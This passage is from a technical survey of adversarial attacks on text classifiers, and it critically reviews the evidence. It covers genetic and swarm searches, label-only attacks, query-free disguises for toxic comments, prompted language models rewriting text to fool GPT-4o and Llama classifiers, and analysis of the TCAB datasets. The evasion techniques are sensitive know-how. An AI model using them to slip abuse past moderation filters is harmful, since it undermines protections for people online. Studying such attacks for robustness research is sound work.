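which adds up the absolute sizes of all the derivatives for that word. As in HotFlip, a single pass in each direction covers the whole text, so the attack makes no deletion queries, but it needs gradient access. Attacking 1,000 long movie reviews took A2T 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler. Switching TextFooler to gradient ranking, with everything else unchanged, brought its time down to 8,760 seconds. A2T saved the rest mainly with a smaller network for checking similarity.

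PWWS ranks words by combining two questions: how much the word matters, and how much damage its best substitute does.

score(wᵢ) = (fall in confidence when wᵢ becomes "unknown") × (largest fall from any substitute for wᵢ)

An important word with no effective synonym therefore ranks lower. The drawback is that PWWS must test the substitutes for every word before making its first edit.

A ranking can also go out of date, because the classifier may rely more on "ending" once the attack has replaced "contrived". A full greedy search avoids this by testing every substitute for every word in each round and keeping the best edit. The number of queries then grows with W² × T. Beam search does the same but keeps the best b versions instead of one, which multiplies the number of queries by b. It can still find a successful attack when the edit that looked best in the first round doesn't lead to one.

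### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

Other attacks maintain a population of edited texts. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the attack that TCAB and others call Genetic. For every edit, the attack picks a random word, favoring words with many neighbors, and finds that word's eight nearest neighbors among the counter-fitted vectors. It uses a language model to select the four that best fit the context, then inserts the one that most raises the victim's confidence in the wrong label.

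The attack then works as follows:

1. Make 60 versions of the text, applying the routine once to each.
2. Query the victim for every version. A version's fitness is the victim's confidence in the wrong label.
3. If the fittest version has flipped the label, stop.
4. Otherwise, copy the fittest version unchanged into the next generation.
5. Fill the other 59 places with children. Draw two parents for each child, with fitter versions more likely to be drawn, and take each word from one parent or the other at random.
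6. Apply the routine once to each child and return to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

If one version has replaced "dull" and another has replaced "contrived", their child can inherit both edits, which together may flip the label even if neither does alone. One successful attack changed "terrible acting, terrible plot" in a review to "horrific acting, horrific plot" and replaced three other words. The classifier's prediction went from "negative" with 78.0% confidence to "positive" with 59.8% confidence.

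Against an LSTM on movie reviews, Genetic succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Alzantot and colleagues cut the reviews to 100 words and allowed at most a fifth of the words to change. Repeatedly applying the editing routine to a single text succeeded only 52% of the time, which they present as evidence for using a population of texts. This evidence is weak because the routine picks words at random, and a search that ranked the words would have been a stronger baseline.

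TCAB also includes two variants of this attack. FasterGenetic, a faster version from *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019), uses the same kinds of substitutes and constraints, according to TextAttack's *Attack Recipes CommandLine Use*. IGA, which turned "amateurish" into "enthusiastic", does not use a language model to check the context. A language model would probably not have prevented that mistake, since "the acting is enthusiastic" is an ordinary sentence.

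Zang and colleagues combined their HowNet substitutes with particle swarm optimization (PSO), a method inspired by flocking birds. It also starts with 60 versions of the text, each with one word replaced. The algorithm stores the best form each version has taken so far and the best form overall. In each round, it may copy some words into a version from that version's own best form, and then some from the overall best. During the search, the chance of the first step falls from 80% to 20% and the chance of the second rises from 20% to 80%, so the search explores widely at first and converges later.

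After moving, a version may also receive a new random replacement, with probability

P = max(0, 1 − 2 × changed words / all words)

A version with a quarter of its words changed has a 50% chance of another replacement, and the chance falls to zero once half the words have changed. This keeps the swarm from moving too far from the original text.

### What each search costs

*Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) compared the search methods using identical substitutes and constraints. The table shows its results for a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews, with WordNet synonyms as substitutes and no limit on queries. In the second column, p is the population size and g is the number of rounds.

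| Search method | Queries grow with | Success rate | Queries per successful attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random order | W × T | 53.9% | 118 | 11.2% |
| Greedy, gradient ranking | W × T | 53.7% | 94 | 9.1% |
| Greedy, deletion ranking | W × T | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% |
| Greedy, PWWS ranking | W × T | 58.2% | 395 | 6.1% |
| Full greedy search | W² × T | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% |
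| Beam search, b = 8 | b × W² × T | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% |

Ranking by deletion barely beats a random order here, unlike in the TextFooler experiment, because the two experiments had different rules. Jin and colleagues fixed the share of words that the random version could change, whereas Yoo and colleagues let every method continue until it ran out of words. An attack that can edit every word will eventually reach the important ones, so in this setting ranking mainly reduces the number of edits. Ranking made a bigger difference with HowNet substitutes, which give the attack more options per word. With these, deletion ranking succeeded on 91.9% of the same reviews and random order on 72.3%.

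Attacks that use more queries generally succeed more often or make smaller edits. Full greedy search succeeds more often than deletion ranking and changes about half as many words. The particle swarm has the highest success rate, but it changes about twice as many words as beam search and uses three times as many queries. On short movie reviews it lost its advantage, succeeding 65.4% of the time with 2,078 queries, while beam search succeeded 65.8% of the time with 303.

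The genetic algorithm used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations of victim model, dataset and substitutes that Yoo and colleagues tested, but it had a higher success rate in only one. They recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two and word ranking for longer ones.

The choice of search method also depends on the query budget. Yoo and colleagues capped the number of queries on the two review datasets. The ranking methods did best under low caps, full greedy search and beam search overtook them as the cap rose, and the two population methods lagged behind. A cap of 500 queries per text, as in TCAB, allows the last four methods in the table very little searching on reviews of this length.

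### GAversary, a genetic attack from 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a recent genetic attack called GAversary, which stores each version of a text as a list of changes to the original. To make a new change, it hides a random word and searches for words whose vectors fit the context of up to four words on either side. It keeps the replacement that moves the victim classifier's prediction furthest. A child version inherits each of its parents' replacements with 50% probability.

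Singh and colleagues compared GAversary with BAE and A2T on short movie reviews. One of the models they attacked was WordCNN, a convolutional network that takes whole words as input.

| Attack | WordCNN accuracy | BERT accuracy | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 84.2% | – | – |
| A2T | 44.3% | 59.8% | 12–14% | 16–18 |
| BAE | 27.6% | 36.5% | 13–14% | 59–63 |
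| GAversary | 5.8% | 19.5% | 21% | 92–133 |

GAversary does far more damage, but it changes more than 1.5 times as many words as BAE and uses up to twice as many queries. A2T's low query count can't be compared fairly with theirs, because A2T uses gradients, which the other two attacks cannot access.

GAversary's average of 92 queries per text is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the attack. The paper gives the population size as 60 in its text and 20 in its table of settings. Even with a population of 20, the attack starts by making five replacements in each version of the text, or 100 in all, and choosing each replacement should take at least one query.

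The experiment also can't show that the genetic search is responsible for the gain, because BAE and A2T both reject substitutes that are the wrong part of speech or make the sentence too dissimilar, and GAversary has neither rule. Without them, it changed "cascade over the screen" to "cascade over per screen" in one review, and a "dramatic" piece of filmmaking to a "whopping" one in another. Some of its other substitutes were closer to the original than BAE's. For example, it replaced "tears" with "crying", where BAE used "greed".

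The comparison leaves out TextFooler, which had already reduced the accuracy of similar classifiers more in 2019. On the same kind of short reviews, TextFooler cut WordCNN's accuracy from 78.0% to 2.8% and BERT's from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 14% of the words to attack WordCNN and 17% to attack BERT, fewer than GAversary, but used somewhat more queries per text (123 and 166, respectively).

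## Attacks with little access to the classifier and attacks that rewrite the text

Someone who posts a comment on a website can see whether it stays up, but rarely sees a confidence score. Most of the attacks described so far need scores or gradients, so they suit a researcher with a copy of the model better than an ordinary user. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, argue that real users have only weak signals from what a site flags, plus any publicly available labelled comments. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, point out that querying a classifier repeatedly can cost money and that a stream of near-identical texts may reveal the attack.

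### Searching backwards from a flipped label

The label alone doesn't show whether a first edit helped, so label-only attacks edit the text heavily until the label flips, then undo as many edits as they can without flipping it back.

*Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes the procedure that later attacks start from:

1. Pick 30% of the words at random.
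2. Replace them one by one with random synonyms, querying the victim each time, until the label flips.
3. Put each original word back on its own. Note whether the label stays flipped and how similar the text now is to the original.
4. Restore the words that passed this test for good, in order of similarity, and stop when the next one would flip the label back.

Take the review "The film is dull and the ending is contrived" again. Suppose the attack changes "film" to "movie", "dull" to "drab" and "contrived" to "engineered", and the label flips only after the third change. Restoring "film" doesn't affect the flipped label, but restoring either of the other words changes it back to "negative". So the attack restores only "film" and ends with "The film is drab and the ending is engineered", which is close to what TextFooler found using scores.

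The 2020 attack, HLA, then improves the text with a genetic algorithm, which takes many queries. Later attacks try to use fewer queries. TextHoaxer and LeapAttack estimate a gradient from the labels alone. HQA-Attack uses one synonym at each position to decide what kind of change to look for, so it doesn't have to try every synonym. Guo and colleagues object that all of these attacks are still greedy, because they fix one position and move on to the next without reconsidering.

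### LBA

LBA starts from the same random edits but then samples from the possible combinations of edits. Each round goes as follows:

1. Choose one of the already changed positions at random and insert another random synonym there.
2. Rate the new text x′ without querying the victim, as π(x′) = A(x′) × Q(x′, x). A is higher for positions where changes have often gone with a flipped label so far. Q measures quality. Half of its weight goes to reducing the number of changed words, a quarter to similarity of meaning, and the rest to grammar and fluency.
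3. Compare x′ with the current text x\* by calculating an acceptance rate:

α = min(1, π(x′) g(x\* | x′) / (π(x\*) g(x′ | x\*)))

4. Accept x′ if α is larger than a random number, and only then query the victim. If the label is flipped, try to restore more of the original words, and store the best text found.

The term g adjusts for how similar each text is to the original. The method is modelled on Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to draw samples from a distribution that is too complicated to calculate. It sometimes accepts a worse text, which lets it return to positions that a greedy search could not revisit, and it uses no queries on the texts it rejects. Without the record of past flips, the share of accepted texts that flipped the label fell from 28.8% to 21.8%. The published formula appears to contain an error, since the fluency term rises as the text gets less fluent, but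 that term has only a tenth of the weight in Q.

Guo and colleagues set three query budgets for each dataset, based on how many queries TextFooler needs on average. The table shows results for the smallest and largest budgets on short (MR) and long (IMDB) movie reviews, with BERT as the model under attack. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of words changed.

| Attack | MR, 50 queries | MR, 150 queries | IMDB, 400 queries | IMDB, 1,000 queries |
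|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (sees scores) | 13.7%; 11.4% | 73.2%; 14.9% | 40.3%; 3.1% | 75.0%; 5.4% |
| HLA | 90.7%; 31.0% | 94.6%; 24.1% | 87.3%; 22.9% | 93.3%; 18.8% |
| TextHoaxer | 90.7%; 21.6% | 94.6%; 15.8% | 87.3%; 14.1% | 93.3%; 8.8% |
| HQA-Attack | 90.7%; 25.2% | 94.6%; 14.4% | 87.3%; 17.9% | 93.3%; 10.1% |
| LBA | 90.7%; 14.0% | 94.6%; 12.1% | 87.3%; 4.2% | 93.3%; 3.7% |

The label-only attacks have identical success rates because they all use the same starting procedure. Among them, LBA stays closest to the original text, especially when few queries are allowed.

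The label-only attacks do better in the table because of how they search, so the results don't show that an attacker is better off without scores. TextFooler, which uses scores, spends about 20 of its 50 queries on a short review ranking the words, and it rejects substitutes that change the sentence too much. The label-only attacks begin by accepting almost any synonym that is the right part of speech, so they flip most labels quickly and then try to restore the original meaning.

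On short reviews, label-only attacks often fail to repair the text. Ten volunteers labelled 50 attacked texts per method, produced with the middle budget. They gave LBA's long reviews the original label 90.6% of the time, compared with 64.4% for HLA's. For short reviews, LBA's figure was 70.4%, the best of the five label-only attacks tested, though guessing would score about 50%. An attacker without access to the scores can flip almost as many labels, but many of the flips on short texts may not be real mistakes by the classifier.

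The same starting procedure also works on language models that classify text from a prompt. With the smallest budgets, it flipped GPT-4o's label for 71.7% of short movie reviews and 50.7% of Yelp reviews. LBA's final versions of the reviews changed about a fifth of the words. The edits can be easy to spot, as in a restaurant review that fooled the older Llama 2 after LBA changed the "notch" in "top notch" to "buttocks".

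### Attacks that never query the victim

Fifty queries are few for a laboratory but a lot for someone whose account a moderator might ban. Kurita and colleagues designed an attack that doesn't need any. They trained a simple classifier on 1.78 million public comments with toxicity labels. It gives every word a weight, and they took the 50,000 words with the strongest link to toxicity as a lexicon. The attack then disguises every lexicon word in a comment in one of three ways, chosen at random:

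- It scrambles the inner letters.
- It replaces some letters with lookalikes.
- It substitutes the most similarly spelled word in a dictionary.

It also copies harmless stretches of the comment to the end, to dilute the toxic part. "You are an idiot, read the article" might become "You are an iodit, read the article read the article".

Kurita and colleagues measured recall, the share of toxic comments that a classifier catches. BERT's recall fell from 91.4% to 59.7% on Wikipedia comments and from 72.1% to 34.2% on tweets. A logistic regression classifier, which had no way to handle unfamiliar words, did worse, and its recall on the Wikipedia comments fell from 82.2% to 34.4%. The disguised words caused nearly all of the drop. With only the copied text added, BERT still caught 88.2% of the toxic Wikipedia comments.

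BERT's losses correspond to attack success rates of roughly 35% and 53%. TextBugger, which had access to scores or gradients, succeeded 58% to 95% of the time against toxicity classifiers. The target models and datasets differ, so this comparison gives only a rough idea of how much access helps an attacker. Still, an attack that flips a third of the labels without any feedback is a serious problem for a moderation system, because anyone can run it on any number of comments.

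The disguises probably left the comments toxic to human readers. Ten people rated original and altered versions of 200 comments, half of them toxic, and Kurita and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in toxicity. With only two ratings per version, though, they could have missed a small difference.

An attacker can also practise on proxy models and then send the results to the real target. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, use several proxies at once and look for word replacements that lower a weighted total:

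total = Σₙ wₙ × (proxy n's confidence in the correct label − its highest confidence in a wrong label)

The attacker can't know which proxy most resembles the target, so the attack repeats the search with several sets of weights. Each search changes more words than the rules allow, then undoes the least useful changes until the text is within the limit. The attack then selects texts that should still work if the target differs slightly from the proxies. Liu and colleagues count the attack as a success if any of the selected texts fools the target, so an attacker might have to post several versions.

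### Training a paraphraser to fool the victim

Replacing words one at a time leaves the structure of a sentence as it was. A paraphrase can reorder the sentence or say the same thing in a different way. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, started with a language model that could already paraphrase and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The reward for a paraphrase x′ was

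r(x, x′) = max(0, min(10, 35 × C × V))

V is the fall in the victim's confidence in the correct label. C is 1 if the paraphrase passes every automatic check and 0 otherwise. The checks require a sentence similarity of at least 0.8, acceptable English and no apparent contradiction of the original. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from ordinary paraphrasing. The reward is capped at 10, so a paraphrase that lowers the victim's confidence by 29 points gets the maximum reward even if the predicted label doesn't change.

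During training, the model learned some odd edits, such as inserting phone numbers, repeating phrases and turning "fails to hit" into "fails to fail to hit". It also softened reviews by adding "nonetheless" at the end, and sometimes cut a sentence to two words. Roth and colleagues added rules against such linking words and against large changes in length, but not against many of the other edits.

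After training, the model wrote 48 paraphrases of each text, and the attack succeeded if any of them passed the checks and changed the label. The best version succeeded on 85.5% of sentences from movie reviews and 88.1% of sentences from financial news, compared with 14.5% and 11.3% for the untrained paraphraser. The paper's text reports lower figures for the trained model, 61.9% and 82.0%, without explaining the difference. Results varied a lot between training runs, so the higher figures may overstate how well the attack usually works.

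Under the same checks, TextFooler succeeded on 67.7% of the movie sentences with an average of 52 queries. The strongest attack in the comparison, which could replace, add and delete words, reached 93.9% but needed 976 queries. The paraphraser used only 48 queries, but that count excludes its training, during which the victim repeatedly scored paraphrases of nearly 3,000 texts. The training also required the victim's confidence scores.

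Three of the paper's co-authors checked whether the attacked texts kept their original label, without knowing which method had produced each text. They judged that 59% of the trained model's outputs kept it, compared with 50% for the strongest word-editing attack. The untrained paraphraser kept the label every time. The sample covered only 41 original sentences, all from financial news, so the nine-point gap between the trained model and the word-editing attack is weak evidence that paraphrasing preserves labels better.

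The reward helps to explain this loss. It rises as the classifier's confidence in the original label falls, and one reliable way to make a classifier less sure that a sentence is negative is to make the sentence less negative. One successful attack changed a statement that net sales had "decreased to" EUR 49.8 million to say that they "were limited to" that amount. The classifier changed its label from negative to neutral, which isn't an unreasonable reading of the new sentence.

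### Language models that write the attack

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, attack classifiers by prompting existing language models, without training them. Their main attack, DyDec, needs only the victim's label and uses models in four roles. The first explains why the victim might have chosen its label, the second turns that explanation into instructions, the third rewrites the text, and the fourth scores the result's similarity to the original. If the label hasn't changed or the similarity score is too low, the attack tries again with this feedback, for up to eight rounds. A simpler version, StaDec, leaves out the first two roles.

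On 100 severely toxic comments, DyDec succeeded 86% of the time against Llama-3-70B and 75% against GPT-4o. On hateful or offensive tweets, it succeeded 98.9% of the time against Llama and 96.8% against GPT-4o. An earlier attack, in which a language model adds typos, swaps synonyms or paraphrases without feedback, flipped none of the toxic comments. DyDec cost about seven cents per text with GPT-4o. Among its successful rewrites of toxic comments, 68% of those written with GPT-4o and 91% of those written with Llama also fooled a separate BERT toxicity classifier.

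Much of this success probably comes from making the text less toxic. In one example, a tweet rates a woman on a scale of one to ten and calls her a sexist name. DyDec's instructions called for a respectful version, and the rewrite refers to her as "this person". In another, a furious, obscene attack on a Wikipedia editor becomes a firm complaint about the editor's work. A moderator might well leave both rewrites up, in which case the classifier hasn't made a mistake.

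Sultana and colleagues acknowledge that many rewrites were less aggressive than the originals. They relied on a language model to judge similarity and did not ask people whether the texts were still toxic, so the true success rate on toxic comments could be far lower. The sentence encoder gave GPT-4o's toxic rewrites an average similarity of 0.46, below the 0.8 that TextBugger requires. Sultana and colleagues reply that such encoders are unreliable, and the same encoder did give 0.82 to a pair of sentences, one calling a project a complete success and the other calling it a complete failure. But the encoder's unreliability doesn't show that the rewrites kept their meaning.

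### Toxic text without toxic words

People can also be abusive without using an abusive word. *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the Chinese example "His keyboard is probably busier than his brain." A word-swap attack replaces the insulting word, but this sentence doesn't contain one.

Kang and colleagues built CITA, a system that generates toxic Chinese replies to online discussions to test detectors. They first trained a language model on toxic replies, then used reinforcement learning to make its output more indirect. Finally, smaller models disguised some of the characters, for example with emoji or characters that sound the same. The attack's success rate averaged 69.5% across seven detectors, ranging from 41.6% for DeepSeek-R1 to 91.8% for a commercial moderation service.

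These figures give the share of texts judged toxic that a detector marked as safe. They don't measure how often an edit flips a correct label, because CITA writes new texts and has no originals to compare them with. The same detectors missed 52% to 60% of the toxic texts in five public Chinese datasets, so the miss rate on CITA's texts was only about ten points higher than on the hardest of these. Most of the increase during CITA's development came from indirect wording, which raised the miss rate from 59.5% to 68.4%. Disguising characters added 1.1 points. English benchmarks built on typos and synonyms therefore leave out indirectly worded abuse, which current detectors handle badly.

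CITA's texts also appear to have stayed harmful more reliably than DyDec's. Three annotators gave the final texts an average of 3.97 out of 5 for harmfulness. Their harmfulness depended on a second reward for keeping the harmful intent and sounding natural. When Kang and colleagues removed it and rewarded the model only for getting past a detector, 9.6% of its output was still toxic, compared with 77.5% with both rewards.

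## The sentiment and toxicity datasets

Most benchmarks start from texts that people have already written and labelled, although CITA wrote its own toxic texts. TCAB takes its texts from six public English datasets. The sizes and average lengths in the table come from Asthana and colleagues.

| Dataset | Source | Size | Average length | Class balance | Origin of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
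| SST-2 | Phrases from movie reviews | 68,221 | 19 words | Slightly more positive than negative | Crowdworkers' ratings |
| IMDB | Movie reviews | 50,000 | 231 words | Half positive, half negative | Reviewers' own star ratings |
| Climate Change | Tweets, 2015–2018 | 62,356 | 17 words | Three classes, uneven | Three reviewers, who all had to agree |
| Wikipedia Talk | Comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages | 159,686 | 68 words | 9.6% toxic | Majority of several crowdworkers |
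| Hatebase | Tweets containing words from a hate speech lexicon | 24,783 | 14 words | 83.2% toxic | Majority of three or more crowdworkers, with two classes merged |
| Civil Comments | Comments on news sites, 2015–2017 | 1,804,874 | 51 words | 8% toxic | Majority of up to ten crowdworkers, sometimes more |

### Movie reviews

SST-2 comes from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains 11,855 movie-review sentences that a parser split into phrases. Crowdworkers rated the phrases on a scale from very negative to very positive. SST-2 leaves out the neutral ones and labels the rest positive or negative. Many of the phrases are only a few words long, so the 19-word average is probably for complete sentences.

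The IMDB labels come from reviewers' star ratings of movies. High ratings count as positive and low ratings as negative, and the dataset leaves out reviews with middling ratings. The labels therefore record the writer's opinion, whereas those in the other five datasets record a reader's judgement. A reader might guess the wrong rating for a long review that mixes praise and complaints, even before an attack changes any words.

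### Climate tweets labelled by stance

TCAB treats Climate Change as a sentiment dataset, and its official name includes the word "sentiment". Gani and Chalaguine (2022), in *Feature Engineering vs BERT on Twitter Data*, point out that its labels are really about stance, meaning whether the writer accepts a claim. They describe four classes:

- "Pro" tweets support the belief in man-made climate change (52%).
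- "Anti" tweets reject it (9%).
- "Neutral" tweets do neither (18%).
- "News" tweets link to factual news about the climate (21%).

Stance and sentiment can differ. A despairing tweet about melting glaciers is negative in tone but "pro" in stance. One tweet in the "anti" class calls climate change "an interesting hustle". Replacing "hustle" with "challenge" would hardly change the tone, but it would remove the suggestion that climate change is a scam.

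Asthana and colleagues name their three classes positive, neutral and negative, and don't explain what happened to the news tweets. Gani and Chalaguine put the original dataset at 43,943 tweets, and so does *Augmented CARDS* (2024), a study of climate misinformation. TCAB's version has over 18,000 more, although dropping the news class should have made it smaller. TCAB's human raters later scored attacked tweets for sentiment, so their scores may be weak evidence of whether a tweet kept its original stance.

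### Turning votes into labels

The Wikipedia data began with *Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016), a study of personal attacks in comments from the pages where editors discuss articles and each other. Only 0.9% of randomly chosen comments contained a personal attack, too few to train a classifier well, so the study added comments that users had written around the time Wikipedia blocked them for personal attacks. The study found attacks in 16.9% of those. At least ten crowdworkers labelled each comment.

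TCAB uses a related dataset, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, in which crowdworkers judged whether comments were toxic. Its 159,686 comments in TCAB equal the combined total of the 127,820 training and 31,866 test comments used in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017). *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. In TCAB, 9.6% of the comments are toxic, far above the rate of attacks in random comments, which suggests that this dataset also contains extra comments from blocked users.

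Other papers often call the Wikipedia data "Jigsaw", after the Google research group behind a competition that used it. Jigsaw also sponsored the labelling of Civil Comments, and TCAB's copy of that dataset comes from another Jigsaw competition, so the name can refer to either dataset.

Civil Comments was a commenting platform for news sites. It closed in 2017 and released about two million public comments. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, asked raters to call each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Not Toxic" or "Hard to Say". According to Sketch Engine's *Toxicity Corpus*, the resulting toxicity score is the share of raters who considered the comment toxic:

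toxicity score = raters who call the comment toxic / all raters of the comment

Researchers usually turn this score into a yes-or-no label by majority vote, as in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023). TensorFlow describes the same rule for the competition version of the Wikipedia data. With ten raters, a comment with four toxic votes is labelled non-toxic, and one with six is labelled toxic. A comment with five is labelled toxic if the rule requires at least half of the votes, but non-toxic if it requires more than half.

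Wulczyn and colleagues found that most comments did not get a unanimous vote from raters, which the final label doesn't show. The raters' agreement score was 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers also trained classifiers on the share of raters who called a comment an attack, so seven votes out of ten gave a target of 0.7. Their best classifier of this kind scored a random attack above a random harmless comment 96.6% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the same network trained on majority labels. The difference is small, but it means that training on majority labels discards information that is useful even for predicting those labels.

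A comment that six of ten raters called toxic has the same label as one that all ten called toxic, but it is probably much easier to attack. If the classifier has learned to give such comments toxicity scores close to 50%, a small edit can push the score below 50%. But if the edit also makes the comment mild enough that two of the six raters change their minds, the correct label becomes non-toxic, and the classifier's new prediction is correct.

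Civil Comments may contain many such borderline cases. TCAB's test set was a tenth of the dataset, or about 180,000 comments, of which about 14,400 should be toxic. DeepWordBug succeeded 30,000 times at a success rate of 99%, so it attacked each of the three victims about 10,100 times. If Asthana and colleagues attacked every eligible comment, the victims recognized only about 70% of the toxic comments before any changes. The same calculation gives about 80% for Wikipedia and 97% for Hatebase. A classifier that misses 30% of toxic comments probably catches many others only narrowly, which could explain why all twelve attacks succeeded more often on Civil Comments than on the other two toxicity datasets.

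The toxic comments in Civil Comments are also mostly insults. In the validation set of 97,320 comments, *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers* (2024) counts 7,671 toxic ones, of which 5,769 are insults and only 224 are threats. An insult often depends on one or two words, so an attack has few words to change.

### Tweets collected by keyword

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, collected the tweet dataset that TCAB calls Hatebase. They started with a list of words and phrases from Hatebase.org, where internet users report terms they consider hate speech. They searched Twitter for these terms and found 33,458 users, whose timelines held 85.4 million tweets. From these, they drew a random sample of about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three crowdworkers labeled each tweet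 as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither.

Although every tweet in the sample contained a listed term, a majority of raters called only 5% of them hate speech, and the raters were unanimous about only 1.3%. The counts in *HateCheck* (2020), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, show how much depends on merging the three classes into two:

| Original class | Tweets | TCAB's label | HateCheck's label |
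|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 1,430 | Toxic | Hateful |
| Offensive | 19,190 | Toxic | Non-hateful |
| Neither | 4,163 | Non-toxic | Non-hateful |

TCAB's version of the Davidson data is 83.2% toxic, and HateCheck's is 5.8% hateful. A tweet that quotes a crude rap lyric may well count as toxic in the first and non-hateful in the second. Classifiers trained on "the Davidson data" in two different papers may therefore be trained for different tasks.

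TCAB's merger also removes the hardest distinction, which is between hateful and offensive tweets. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained had 91% precision over all three classes but misclassified almost 40% of the hate speech. A classifier trained on the merged labels mainly has to separate tweets with offensive language from tweets that matched the list by accident, for example because they contained "bird" or "charlie". It can do much of this by learning which words are offensive.

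The errors that Davidson and colleagues found fit this explanation. Their classifier failed to flag a slur-free tweet saying that people who aren't Anglo-Saxon Protestants have no right to be alive in the United States. It also wrongly flagged a tweet that praised an openly gay actor.

Classifiers trained on other datasets can also learn to rely on keywords. Dixon and colleagues found the word "gay" in 3% of toxic Wikipedia comments but only 0.5% of all comments. Since 9.6% of all comments were toxic, more than half of those containing the word were toxic. Early classifiers trained on this data gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In Civil Comments, 28% of the comments that mention homosexuality are toxic, compared with 8% overall.

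An attacker can exploit a classifier's reliance on keywords by disguising the keyword and leaving the rest of the abuse unchanged. In one of TCAB's Wikipedia examples, a comment calls its target a "moron" and also mentions "fools" and people with "no brains". A victim model classified the comment as toxic with 98.3% confidence. After TextBugger changed "moron" to "moon", the model classified it as non-toxic with 68.4% confidence.

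Hatebase is still harder to attack than Civil Comments. Many of its most hateful tweets contain several slurs, so disguising one leaves the others. Five out of six tweets in the dataset are toxic, which may also make a classifier trained on it less likely to label a text with an unfamiliar word as harmless.

### Short and long texts

Texts in SST-2, Climate Change and Hatebase average between 14 and 19 words. In texts this short, the label often depends on a single word, as in "the acting is amateurish". An attacker finds that word quickly, but may not find a substitute that keeps the meaning.

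A long review offers many more places to edit, and a few changed words are a small share of the text, but finding the right words takes more queries. TextFooler needs 231 queries to rank the words of an average IMDB review by deleting them one at a time, plus one for the original. That leaves 268 of TCAB's 500 queries for testing substitutes. TextFooler considers up to 50 substitutes per word, so in the worst case it can fully test only five words. It has 480 queries left after ranking the words of a 19-word text.

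TCAB's IMDB classifiers use only the first 128 tokens of a review, which leaves out roughly the second half of an average one. Edits beyond that limit can't change the prediction, so an attack that deletes words there to measure their importance wastes those queries.

The success rates suggest that the need to query the victim model is a large part of the problem. TextFooler succeeded on 94% of SST-2 texts but only 51% of the longer IMDB reviews. VIPER, which replaces letters without feedback from the victim model, succeeded more often on IMDB (88%) than on SST-2 (63%).

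For the toxicity datasets, average length is a less reliable guide to how hard the attacks are, because the averages include all comments and TCAB attacks only toxic ones. Dixon and colleagues found that toxic comments on Wikipedia tend to be shorter.

### Attacks in one direction

Sentiment attacks run both ways, but toxicity attacks usually run only from toxic to non-toxic, because the usual aim is to evade a filter.

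Making a harmless comment look toxic is probably harder than hiding abuse. An attacker can hide abuse by altering the words that the classifier recognizes as abusive. To make a harmless comment look toxic, the attacker has to add something that raises the classifier's toxicity score but doesn't seem toxic to a human reader. A harmless mention of an identity such as "gay" might do this, but most typos and synonyms won't.

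The success rate of a sentiment attack averages two directions, negative to positive and positive to negative. If an attack flips 90% of negative reviews and 50% of positive ones, and the classifier labeled equal numbers of each correctly before the attack, the overall success rate is 70%. A toxicity attack with the same success rate has been tested in only one direction, probably the easier one, so the equal rates don't show that the two classifiers are equally robust.

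Accuracy under attack is even harder to compare, because toxic comments are rare in two of the datasets. In a sample of 1,000 comments with the class balance of Civil Comments, 80 are toxic. A classifier might recognize 56 of those and be 95% accurate overall. If an attack flips 55 of the 56, the classifier catches only one of the 80 toxic comments, but its accuracy falls only to 89.5%. A program that labelled every comment non-toxic would be 92% accurate. On a sentiment dataset where the attacker targets both classes, a classifier with the same clean accuracy would be about 2% accurate after an attack with the same success rate.

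Climate Change differs again because it has three classes and any wrong label counts as a successful attack. An attack on a "pro" tweet can succeed by making it look neutral, without making it look like climate change denial. The neutral class is also hard to recognize in the original tweets. When Gani and Chalaguine trained BERT on all four classes, only half of the tweets it labeled neutral were actually neutral.

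Sentiment and toxicity datasets also differ in how often a successful attack causes a real classifier error. TCAB's human raters found that about 81% of attacked toxicity texts kept their label, compared with about half of the attacked sentiment texts. A comment with several insults usually stays toxic when an attack changes one of them, but a short review may have only one word that expresses an opinion, and changing it can change the review's sentiment.

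## How the victim models are chosen

A benchmark needs a victim model, the classifier that attacks try to fool, as well as a dataset of labeled texts. Researchers can train their own victim model, which other people can rebuild, or attack a service that a company runs. A service is closer to what real attackers face, but the company can change it or shut it down.

TCAB's developers, Asthana and colleagues, trained their own victim models. They fine-tuned three pretrained networks, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, separately on each of the six datasets, producing eighteen victims. Fine-tuning continues a pretrained network's training on labeled examples of one task. XLNet, which dates from 2019 like RoBERTa, learns language by predicting the words of a sentence in varying orders.

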